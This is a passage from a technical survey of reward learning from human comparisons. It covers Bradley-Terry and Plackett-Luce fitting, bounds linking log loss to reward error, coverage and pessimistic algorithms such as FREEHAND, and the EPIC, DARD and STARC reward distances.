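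Multiplying the reward by 10 does not affect a greedy optimiser, but for a KL-penalised one it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10. The appropriate measure therefore depends partly on the optimiser. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study best-of-N, which draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Rescaling the reward does not change which response is returned, so they object to squared error and propose a form of pairwise accuracy that counts ties as half. They prove that if this ordering error is small and $N$ is well chosen, best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate, where the win rate is the probability of beating a response from the reference policy. With the faulty model in the table, best-of-N returns the bad response 0.1% of the time when $N = 10$ and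 almost always when $N = 100{,}000$.

Their guarantee does not extend to expected reward. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ordering error is compatible with large regret in expected reward, since a few misordered pairs may have very large reward differences. Assessing how bad the bad responses are requires a measure that accounts for the size of these differences.

### What comparisons can and cannot identify

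*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of the size can be learned from comparisons in multi-step tasks with unlimited data. For each type of data, it describes the full set of reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a purpose if every function in that set gives the same result. For example, ambiguity among reward functions that share their best policies is harmless if the goal is only to find a best policy.

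Of the data in their catalogue that involve only comparisons, noisy choices between trajectory fragments of any length are the most informative. They determine the reward of every transition that can occur, including its absolute level, because one of the fragments is empty and has a reward of zero. People who label language model responses do not compare them with the empty fragment, so their choices leave an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt.

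Noisy comparisons between complete trajectories that begin at the task's starting states reveal somewhat less. They cannot distinguish reward functions that divide the same total differently among the steps (a change known as potential shaping), and they give no information about the reward of unreachable transitions. The second limitation matters if the policy will later act in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

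Perfectly consistent choices are less informative than noisy ones, because they reveal only an order. Under Bradley-Terry noise, how often people choose the worse option shows how much worse it is. Suppose an agent can either accept a certain outcome worth $v$ or take a gamble with equal odds of an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0. It should gamble if $v = 0.4$ and decline if $v = 0.6$. Consistent people rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases. Bradley-Terry choosers prefer the outcome worth 1 to the certain one 65% of the time when $v = 0.4$ and 60% of the time when $v = 0.6$, so their choices show whether the agent should gamble. Consistent choices between gambles would show this too, since they determine rewards up to a positive scale and changes that leave the best policy the same.

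This method recovers the sizes of reward differences only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. Zhu and colleagues mention that one can divide all rewards by a temperature, which sets how noisy the choices are. If people are half as consistent as the fit assumes, every recovered difference is half its true size. Other errors in the noise model distort the differences unevenly. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a true difference of 5 produces a choice rate of 94.4%, which a plain Bradley-Terry fit converts to a difference of 2.8. Sriraman and Block doubt that any meaningful numerical reward exists when the only evidence is comparisons. That conclusion is too strong if a true reward generates the choices, but the recovered sizes are no more reliable than the noise model.

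The choice of pairs can leave a more harmful ambiguity. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never a response from one pair with a response from the other. Even unlimited data would then determine only the difference within each pair, not whether A is better than C. Density ratios for single responses would not show the problem, because every response is common in the data, but a model that fits perfectly could still score the wrong pair higher. For responses with no shared features, Zhu and colleagues require that comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through a chain. Drawing the responses in each pair independently from one distribution eventually satisfies this condition, because every possible pair occurs.

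### From low log loss to small reward errors

Where comparisons do determine the differences, a low log loss implies accurate differences, through two inequalities.

Excess log loss first limits the error in choice probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on the KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{excess log loss}).$$

The next step converts probabilities into rewards. By the mean value theorem, $\hat p - p^* = \sigma'(z)\,(\hat\Delta - \Delta^*)$ for some $z$ between the two differences, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. If all the differences lie between $-D$ and $D$, the slope is never smaller than its value at $D$. Dividing by it gives

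$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta^*| \le \kappa\,|\hat p - p^*|, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\min_{|z|\le D}\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{D} + e^{-D}.$$

Together, the two inequalities bound the mean squared error of differences by $\kappa^2/2$ times the excess log loss.

The factor $\kappa$ is about 5 when differences reach 1, about 150 when they reach 5, and about 22,000 when they reach 10. If the excess log loss is 0.001, the root mean squared error of the differences is at most 0.11 for $D = 1$ and at most 3.4 for $D = 5$. The second bound is nearly useless because the differences themselves are no larger than 5.

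$\kappa$ grows because lopsided comparisons carry little information. Reward differences of 0 and 1 give choice rates of 50% and 73%, and a few dozen comparisons are usually enough to distinguish them. Differences of 4 and 5 give 98.2% and 99.3%, which take many hundreds of comparisons to distinguish. The bound applies the smallest slope to every pair, so it is pessimistic when most compared responses are close in quality.

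In practice one cannot measure the excess log loss without knowing the true reward's own log loss. Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the excess through the number of comparisons. If the reward family contains the true reward and is bounded, then with high probability any model whose likelihood is close to the best achieved has choice probabilities close to the true ones. Song and colleagues use a version for the best-fitting model in a finite family. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

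$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta - \Delta^*)^2\big] \le \frac{c\,\kappa^2 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions in the family and $c$ is a constant. For infinite families, Zhan and colleagues replace $|\mathcal{R}|$ with a count of the choice models that are noticeably different from one another. For a linear reward with $d$ features, the logarithm of that count grows roughly in proportion to $d$. Because $\kappa$ enters squared, the same guarantee takes about 870 times as many comparisons when differences reach 5 as when they reach 1.

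Long tasks make this worse, since the rewards of many steps add up. If each of ten steps can earn up to 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as 10. Zhan and colleagues suggest asking people to compare single actions instead. They assume that people judge an action by the total reward it leads to if the agent acts optimally afterwards. One action often changes that total only slightly, so $\kappa$ can stay small. However, labellers have to foresee the consequences of each action.

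These difficulties do not arise for the faulty model in the three-response example. The reward differences reach only 1, so the excess log loss of 0.00006 limits their squared error to 0.0007, and the actual value is 0.0005. Low log loss therefore does imply accurate reward differences on the data in this example, and the greedy policy fails because it departs from the data distribution.

### Ranking several responses at once

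Labellers often see more than two responses to a prompt. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by assuming that people pick the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $y_1$ is the top response and $y_K$ the last, the ranking has probability

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r^*(x,y_j)}}.$$

With $K = 2$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. When people pick only the best of four, as Ziegler's labellers did, only the first factor applies.

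One can fit a reward model by maximising this probability, or by splitting each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treating them as separate comparisons. OpenAI used the second method for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure.

In the three-response example, people rank good above fair above bad with probability 0.32 under Plackett-Luce, but multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.28. The product is too low because three separate comparisons can also form a cycle, with good beating fair, fair beating bad and bad beating good. The pairwise version gives such cycles a total probability of 0.21, although no ranking can produce them.

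Splitting a ranking into pairs still gives the right answer with enough data, because each pair within a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model when taken alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, both methods converge to the true reward differences on the data. They also show that fitting the whole ranking gives less variable estimates when the sample is large. Their finite-sample bound grows with $K$ only for the whole-ranking method, which would suggest that splitting is better, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

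Simulations by Zhu and colleagues agree with the large-sample theory. They drew three-dimensional features and true reward weights at random, and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both methods converged, but the whole-ranking fit had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from one judgment, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. People struggle to rank many items at once, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to rank no more than seven.

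### Converting one measure into another

Conversely, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that a small squared error in the rewards limits both the error in choice probabilities and the Bradley-Terry loss. This direction doesn't require bounded rewards, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4.

Accuracy is harder to guarantee because a reward model with a tiny squared error can still rank two almost equally good responses in the wrong order. The guarantee therefore covers only pairs whose true rewards differ by at least some margin $g$. To rank such a pair in the wrong order, the model's estimate of the difference must be off by at least $g$.

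The table assumes that choice probabilities are sigmoid and that the two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each conversion averages both measures over that distribution, so none of them bounds the error on an optimised policy's responses.

| From a low value of | To a low value of | Guarantee | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess log loss | Choice-probability distance | Mean squared distance is at most 1/2 of the excess | None, but one must know the true reward's log loss |
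| Choice-probability distance | Squared error of differences | At most $\kappa^2$ times the mean squared distance | All differences lie between $-D$ and $D$ |
| Squared error of differences | Choice-probability distance | Mean squared distance is at most 1/16 of the error | None |
| Squared error of differences | Excess log loss | At most 1/8 of the error | None |
| Squared error of differences | Squared error of rewards | Exactly 1/2 of the error, after the best correction $c(x)$ | None, but $c(x)$ remains unknown |
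| Squared error of rewards | Squared error of differences | At most twice the error | None |
| Squared error of differences | Accuracy against the true reward | The share of pairs that are misordered and at least $g$ apart is at most the error divided by $g^2$ | A margin $g$ above zero |
| Accuracy | Any of the other measures | None, since even perfect accuracy leaves the scale open | Not applicable |

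## The view that data must cover the policies that matter

Low error on the data limits regret only if the data distribution covers the right policies. On the coverage view, the data need to cover only one good policy if the optimiser is suitable. Proofs support this view by showing that good coverage of a policy guarantees a result nearly as good as that policy, and that without such coverage there are tasks on which every learning method fails. The guarantee implies that people who collect data should show labellers good responses, but need not search for every bad response that an optimiser might find.

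### Covering every policy or only one

The strictest condition is global coverage. As Song and colleagues define it, there must be a number $C$ such that

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the labelled responses. Some policy always gives the response that is rarest in the data, so $C$ must be at least the number of possible responses. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that number is about $10^{470}$. Restricting the condition to policies near the reference policy makes it weaker.

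Single-policy coverage applies the same ratio to one target policy, usually the best one. In the three-response example, the best policy always gives the good response, which makes up half of the data, so its ratio is 2. Global coverage has a constant of 10,000 in the same example because of the rare bad response.

A greedy optimiser cannot benefit from the smaller number because its regret also depends on how much the reward model overestimates the policy it chooses, which could be any policy. A pessimistic optimiser avoids this dependence by scoring each policy at its lowest expected reward across all plausible reward models. If the true reward is one of those models, no policy's score can exceed its true value. The regret is then at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its score, which depends only on how well the data cover that policy.

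The target can also be a policy other than the best one. If the data miss the best policy but cover a decent one, the pessimistic optimiser still performs about as well as that policy.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for linear rewards, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of a prompt and response, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. In a language model, $\phi$ is usually what remains of the network after one removes its last layer. The algorithm has five steps:

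1. Find the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable.
2. For each of the $n$ compared pairs, compute the difference $z_i$ between the two responses' features. Then form the matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$, which records how strongly the comparisons test each direction in feature space.
3. Keep every $\theta$ for which $(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \hat\theta) \le f^2$. The radius $f$ is proportional to $\kappa\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, which is large enough for the set to contain the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$.
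4. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward over this set, measured relative to a fixed reference vector $v$.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The set is narrow in directions that many comparisons test and wide in the others. Writing $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of a policy's responses, the score in step 4 is

$$\hat\theta \cdot (\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$

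The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. For the best policy, call the norm in the penalty $\Lambda$. This is the feature-space version of the concentrability coefficient, and the regret is at most a constant times

$$\kappa\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The norm depends only on which responses people compare, not on which ones they choose, so one can compute it for any given policy before collecting any labels.

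The reference vector $v$ matters because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. In the earlier two-action example, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the matrix $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the algorithm adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the norm for the first action is about 100 if $v = 0$ and about 1 if $v = (1,0)$. The norm for $v = 0$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

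No other algorithm can improve much on this guarantee in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any $\Lambda \ge 2$ and enough data, every method has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. Their proof uses prompts with three responses each, where the first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve the first response, which is 2% of the data when $\Lambda = 10$. The other 98% don't help determine which response is best. Doubling $\Lambda$ therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same regret. The bound applies to the hardest tasks with a given $\Lambda$, so a method may do better on easier ones.

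### A bandit with four actions

Zhu and colleagues also construct a small problem, with one prompt and four actions, in which ordinary maximum likelihood fails and the pessimistic version succeeds. The true weights are $-1$ on the first feature and $0.1$ on the second. A third feature is zero for every action and serves only to make the weights sum to zero. The last column gives the norm in the penalty for $v = 0$.

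| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it | Norm in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ | about $\sqrt{n}$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1 | $n$ | $\sqrt{n}$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | about 1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between $a_2$ and $a_3$, gives evidence about the first weight. Although $a_2$ is worse than $a_3$ by 1 point, it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, with a regret of at least 1. Further comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ do not correct this mistake.

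The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the greedy policy's expected regret for every $n > 1$. The published proof covers only $n > 500$, but the result also holds for smaller samples. The first weight is still positive whenever $a_2$ beats $a_3$ in their comparison, unless $a_1$ beats $a_2$ in nearly all of six or more comparisons. This exception has a probability of at most about 2%, so the expected regret is at least about 0.26.

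With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt{n}$. The radius $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the penalties on $a_1$ and $a_2$ stay roughly constant while the penalty on $a_4$ goes to zero. With little data the algorithm picks $a_3$, whose regret is only 0.1, and it switches to the best action, $a_4$, once it has more data.

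The greedy policy's failure persists only because the data distribution changes with $n$. The share of comparisons that inform the first weight is $1/n$, so there is always exactly one such comparison. If that share were fixed at, say, 1%, maximum likelihood would eventually learn the first weight and the greedy policy would succeed too. The example therefore shows how badly a greedy policy can do when the data contain little information about some direction, but not that maximum likelihood fails with unlimited data from a fixed distribution.

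### Responses that nobody compared

In the four-action problem, the best action, $a_4$, never appears in the data, so its density ratio is infinite. The data still cover it, because its features $(0,1)$ are the difference between those of $a_1$ and $a_2$. Each comparison of these two bad actions therefore helps to show that $a_4$ is good.

Song and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. If the data contain only mediocre responses, and shared features indicate which other responses are better, a good policy has to move probability from all the responses that labellers compared to the better ones.

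Coverage through features is reliable only if reward depends on those features in the assumed way, because pessimism protects against uncertainty about the weights but not against a wrong choice of features. Suppose the only feature is length, and labellers comparing answers of 100 and 200 words usually prefer the longer one. Once enough comparisons establish that the weight on length is positive, the pessimistic score increases with length without limit. The algorithm then picks the longest answer available, perhaps one of 10,000 words, although nobody has checked whether people like answers that long.

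### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, FREEHAND, works with any bounded family of reward functions that contains the true one. The functions need not be linear, and they can score a whole trajectory at once. It keeps the reward functions that fit the comparisons well and scores each policy by its worst case among them, relative to a reference distribution.

Their concentrability coefficient compares two quantities for each reward function $r$ in the family. Write $g = r^* - r$ for the amount by which $r$ underrates a trajectory. Then

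$$C_r = \sup_{r} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(g(\tau_0) - g(\tau_1))^2\big]}},$$

or zero if that is negative. The numerator is the amount by which $r$ underrates the target policy relative to the reference distribution. The denominator is the typical error of $r$ on compared pairs $(\tau_0, \tau_1)$. The coefficient is large only if some function in the family can fit the comparisons well and still badly underrate the target. With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall against the target policy is at most

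$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c$ is a constant and $|\mathcal{R}|$ again measures the size of the family. For linear rewards, a version of $C_r$ that averages over the actual dataset is never larger than Zhu and colleagues' coefficient.

The three-response example shows how much pessimism can help. Suppose every reward function is admissible and the data distribution is the reference. The coefficient is then 0.71 for the policy that always gives the good response and 71 for the policy that always gives the bad one. On pairs of independently drawn responses, the faulty reward model has a root mean squared error of 0.0156. If every retained model is at least that accurate, FREEHAND's regret is at most $0.71 \times 0.0156 = 0.011$. The greedy policy picks the bad response, for which the same error on the data allows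 a misjudgment of up to $71 \times 0.0156 = 1.1$.

If the target policy is the reference, the coefficient is zero, so with high probability FREEHAND's policy is at least as good as the reference, however small the dataset. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the distribution of one of the two compared trajectories as the reference, so that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour in the data.

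When a task's dynamics are unknown, the algorithm also keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and takes the worst case over both sets. This adds a second error term, which depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the target policy visits.

FREEHAND still depends on the family of functions containing the true reward. If the family does not, the retained set cannot contain it either, and the argument that no policy scores above its true value no longer holds.

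### Whole trajectories and single steps

In tasks with many steps, coverage can be measured per step or per trajectory. The per-step coefficient is the largest ratio, at any step, of how often a state and action occur together under the target policy to how often they do in the data distribution. The per-trajectory coefficient is the largest ratio of an entire trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data distribution. Most theory of learning from fixed data uses the per-step coefficient, which can be far smaller.

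Suppose the target policy always moves left, and the data come from a policy that moves left or right with equal probability. The per-step coefficient is 2. Over 20 steps, the data policy produces the all-left trajectory with probability $1/2^{20}$, so the per-trajectory coefficient is 1,048,576.

Zhan and colleagues prove that a small per-step coefficient is not enough when people compare whole trajectories. In their construction the state never changes, and only the last two actions matter. Half of the trajectories in the data end with left then right, and the other half with right then left. Under the true reward, either every left move in the last two steps earns 1 or every right move does.

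| Last two actions | Share of the data | Total if left earns 1 | Total if right earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every trajectory in the data earns 1 under both rewards, so people comparing two trajectories are equally likely to prefer either one, and their choices give no information about which reward is correct. Any policy's regrets under the two rewards add up to 2, so the expected regret is at least 1 under one of them, no matter how many comparisons there are. This happens even though each action appears half the time at each of the two steps and the per-step coefficient is only 2.

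Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that per-step coverage is enough for learning from trajectory comparisons if the true reward is a sum of rewards for the individual steps. Their proof relies on an inequality for any function $g$ of states and actions:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le H\,C_{\text{step}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

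Here $H$ is the number of steps, $C_{\text{step}}$ is the per-step coefficient of the policy $\pi$, and $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data. If $g$ is the reward model's error at each step, the left side is the squared error in the policy's expected return, and the right side involves only errors on whole trajectories in the data. For the left-right example with 20 steps, the squared error grows by a factor of at most $20 \times 2 = 40$, instead of about a million. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives the first version of this inequality and uses it to show that learning from final outcomes instead of step-by-step rewards increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in $H$.

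Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about the data. Ren and Xie assume that all trajectories come from one policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. If the state never changes, such a policy chooses its last two actions independently. If it picked left and right equally often, left-left and right-right would each make up a quarter of the data, and comparing them would reveal the true reward. In Zhan and colleagues' data, the second action is always the opposite of the first, which no such policy could produce. A mixture of two systems could produce this data if one always ended with left then right and the other with right then left. Preference datasets often mix responses from several models, so they may not satisfy the single-policy assumption.

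Even when per-step coverage is enough, learning from whole-trajectory feedback can take more data than learning from step-by-step rewards. For numerical scores of whole trajectories, Ren and Xie show that reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories when the per-step coefficient is constant, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound for step-by-step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The bound for comparisons depends on $H$ and coverage in the same way, but also includes constants that describe the Bradley-Terry model over the range of possible returns. Like $\kappa$, these constants may be large in long tasks.

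The result also depends on the reward being additive. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory has value only if every step succeeds, such as a mathematical proof, where one invalid step is enough to fail. Even with a per-step coefficient of at most 2, the number of trajectories required can double with each extra step. For 20 steps, their bound implies that no method can guarantee an expected regret below 1/8 with fewer than about 262,000 trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend arbitrarily on the whole trajectory, the amount of data required must grow with the per-trajectory coefficient.

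For language models, the distinction between the two coefficients mostly disappears. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far. The last state and action together contain the entire response, so the per-step coefficient equals the per-trajectory one. Ren and Xie's result helps more in games and robotics, where many trajectories pass through the same states.

Comparing single actions, which Zhan and colleagues suggest as a way to keep $\kappa$ small, also avoids this problem. Their algorithm for this data greedily picks the action with the highest fitted value. The data must include the states that the best policy visits. In each pair, one action must come from a distribution that covers the best policy's choices, and the other from a distribution that covers all available actions. The algorithm does not need pessimism, but it assumes that the best action is rarely close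 in value to an alternative. If the gap in value always exceeds some fixed size, the number of comparisons required grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The regret bound also grows with the number of actions, so the approach suits a game with ten available moves better than a choice among whole texts.

### Whether pessimism is practical

Critics of pessimism object that it is hard to compute. FREEHAND has to find the best policy against the worst reward model in a set with a complicated shape, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally hard in general. They propose replacing the strict limit on fit with a penalty:

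$$\max_\pi \min_r \;\; J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] + \beta \cdot \text{loss}(r),$$

where $J(\pi; r)$ is the policy's expected return under $r$, and $\text{loss}(r)$ is the total log loss of $r$ on the comparisons. Training alternates between two kinds of update. One changes the policy to raise the objective. The other changes the reward model to lower it, by reducing the scores of the policy's behaviour relative to the reference for as long as the comparisons still fit. Each update requires only samples from the policy, the reference and the dataset. Zhan and colleagues expect this to work because a similar method performed well on D4RL, a standard set of tasks for learning from fixed data. However, alternating updates of two neural networks may not find the solution that the theorem describes.

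Ren and Xie's algorithm replaces the search over policies with $K$ rounds of simple updates, which adds a term of order $H^2/\sqrt{K}$ to the regret. In each round, the algorithm still has to find the most pessimistic combination of reward model and value estimate.

Zhu and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to run their algorithm directly when the reward is a neural network. They suggest substituting existing heuristics, such as conservative Q-learning, and penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point. Their error bound is also weaker for nonlinear rewards because it contains a term that does not shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove that term.

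Another objection is that pessimism is too cautious because it neglects excellent responses that are rare in the data. The lower bounds partly answer this by showing that no method can reliably find such responses on the hardest tasks, but real tasks may be easier.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, agree that worst-case reward is often the wrong criterion, and propose minimising worst-case regret instead. For each plausible reward function, they compare the chosen policy with the best policy under that same function:

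$$\min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal{U}} \Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; r) - J(\pi; r)\Big].$$

In the version they implement, the set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every reward function whose scores for a prompt differ from the learned scores by at most $\delta$ in total. (Here $\delta$ is a budget for errors, not a probability.)

If two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0.6 and $\delta = 1$, the policy that maximises worst-case reward splits evenly between them, because the adversary subtracts 1 from whichever response the policy favours. This even split ignores the reward model's ranking. The policy that minimises worst-case regret picks the first response 70% of the time. Its worst-case regret is 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the even split. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the regret-based policy becomes greedy, and as $\delta$ grows, it approaches an even split.

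Minimising worst-case regret is usually much harder than maximising worst-case reward, but Wang and colleagues show that here the problem separates into one small problem per prompt, each with an explicit solution. Their practical algorithm modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The modified version adds a bonus to the learned reward and increases $\delta$ as the policy moves away from the reference. A stronger "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward in their evaluation. The highest gold reward reached during training was 1.43 for the regret-based method, 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for maximising worst-case reward. Matching these peaks in practice would require knowing when to stop training.

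The low score of 0.79 is evidence against one kind of pessimism, but not against FREEHAND or pessimistic maximum likelihood. Wang and colleagues' set gives every response to a prompt the same error budget, however often labellers saw that response. In the three-response example, a budget of 1.1 is just enough to include the true reward. The regret-based policy then gives the bad response 55% of the time and the good one 45%, because the faulty model scores the bad one slightly higher. A pessimistic optimiser whose set comes from the comparisons still gives the good response. One could combine the two approaches by minimising worst-case regret over FREEHAND's set, but Wang and colleagues' explicit solution relies on the simpler shape of their own set.

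## The view that closeness should be judged by its effect on policies

The coverage theorems start from the squared error of a learned reward and bound how much that error can grow under a policy. However, even without distribution shift, squared error is a poor measure of how a reward function will affect a policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that if a reward function is multiplied by a small enough positive number, the squared error between the result and its negative can be made as small as one likes, even though the two rank all policies in opposite order.

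In the three-response example, rewards of 0.01, 0.005 and 0 differ from their negatives by at most 0.02, yet a greedy policy trained on the negatives picks the bad response. Plain distance also fails because a large error can be harmless. Adding 10 to every true reward, for example, gives a squared error of 100 but no regret.

The alternative is to call two reward functions close when replacing one with the other can do little harm. Using this definition requires knowing which changes to a reward function do no harm.

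### Changes that leave the order of policies alone

Let $r(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The results here use a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Three kinds of change to $r$ preserve the order of policies.

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. A robot in a maze, for example, might gain reward for stepping towards the exit and lose reward for stepping back. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in each prompt's rewards, and this constant is a one-step case of potential shaping.

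Redistribution over next states changes the reward for particular outcomes of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for both. Outcomes that cannot happen have no weight in the expectation, so their rewards can take any value.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

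In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate apply it to learning rewards from behaviour instead of comparisons, and ask how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward is also wrong.

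Agreement on the order of all policies can matter, even though the agent follows only the best one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

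### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Three proposed distances use the same method. They canonicalise each reward function, replacing it with a standard representative of all the functions that differ from it only in harmless ways. They then normalise the scale and measure how far apart the results are.

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonical form is

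$$C_{\text{EPIC}}(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from a chosen distribution of states and $A$ is a draw from a chosen distribution of actions. The first two terms in the expectation cancel any potential at $s'$ and $s$, and the last one centres the result. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a "coverage distribution" of transitions, and reports the Pearson distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation ignores scale, so this step normalises and measures at once. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

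EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it can compare rewards before anyone knows where an agent will operate. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same best route if every move succeeds. The best routes differ if the agent sometimes slips, because one of the rewards puts a cliff beside the path. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27.

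The drawback is that the formula averages over jumps between arbitrary pairs of states, many of them physically impossible, where a learned reward may be meaningless. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD):

$$C_{\text{DARD}}(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S',A,S'')\big].$$

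Here $S'$ is a state that the environment can produce from $s$, and $S''$ is one it can produce from $s'$. The last step is again to compute the Pearson distance.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. EPIC and DARD remove only potential shaping when they canonicalise, while a STARC distance must also remove redistribution over next states. The simplest way is to fix any policy $\pi$ and compute

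$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s),$$

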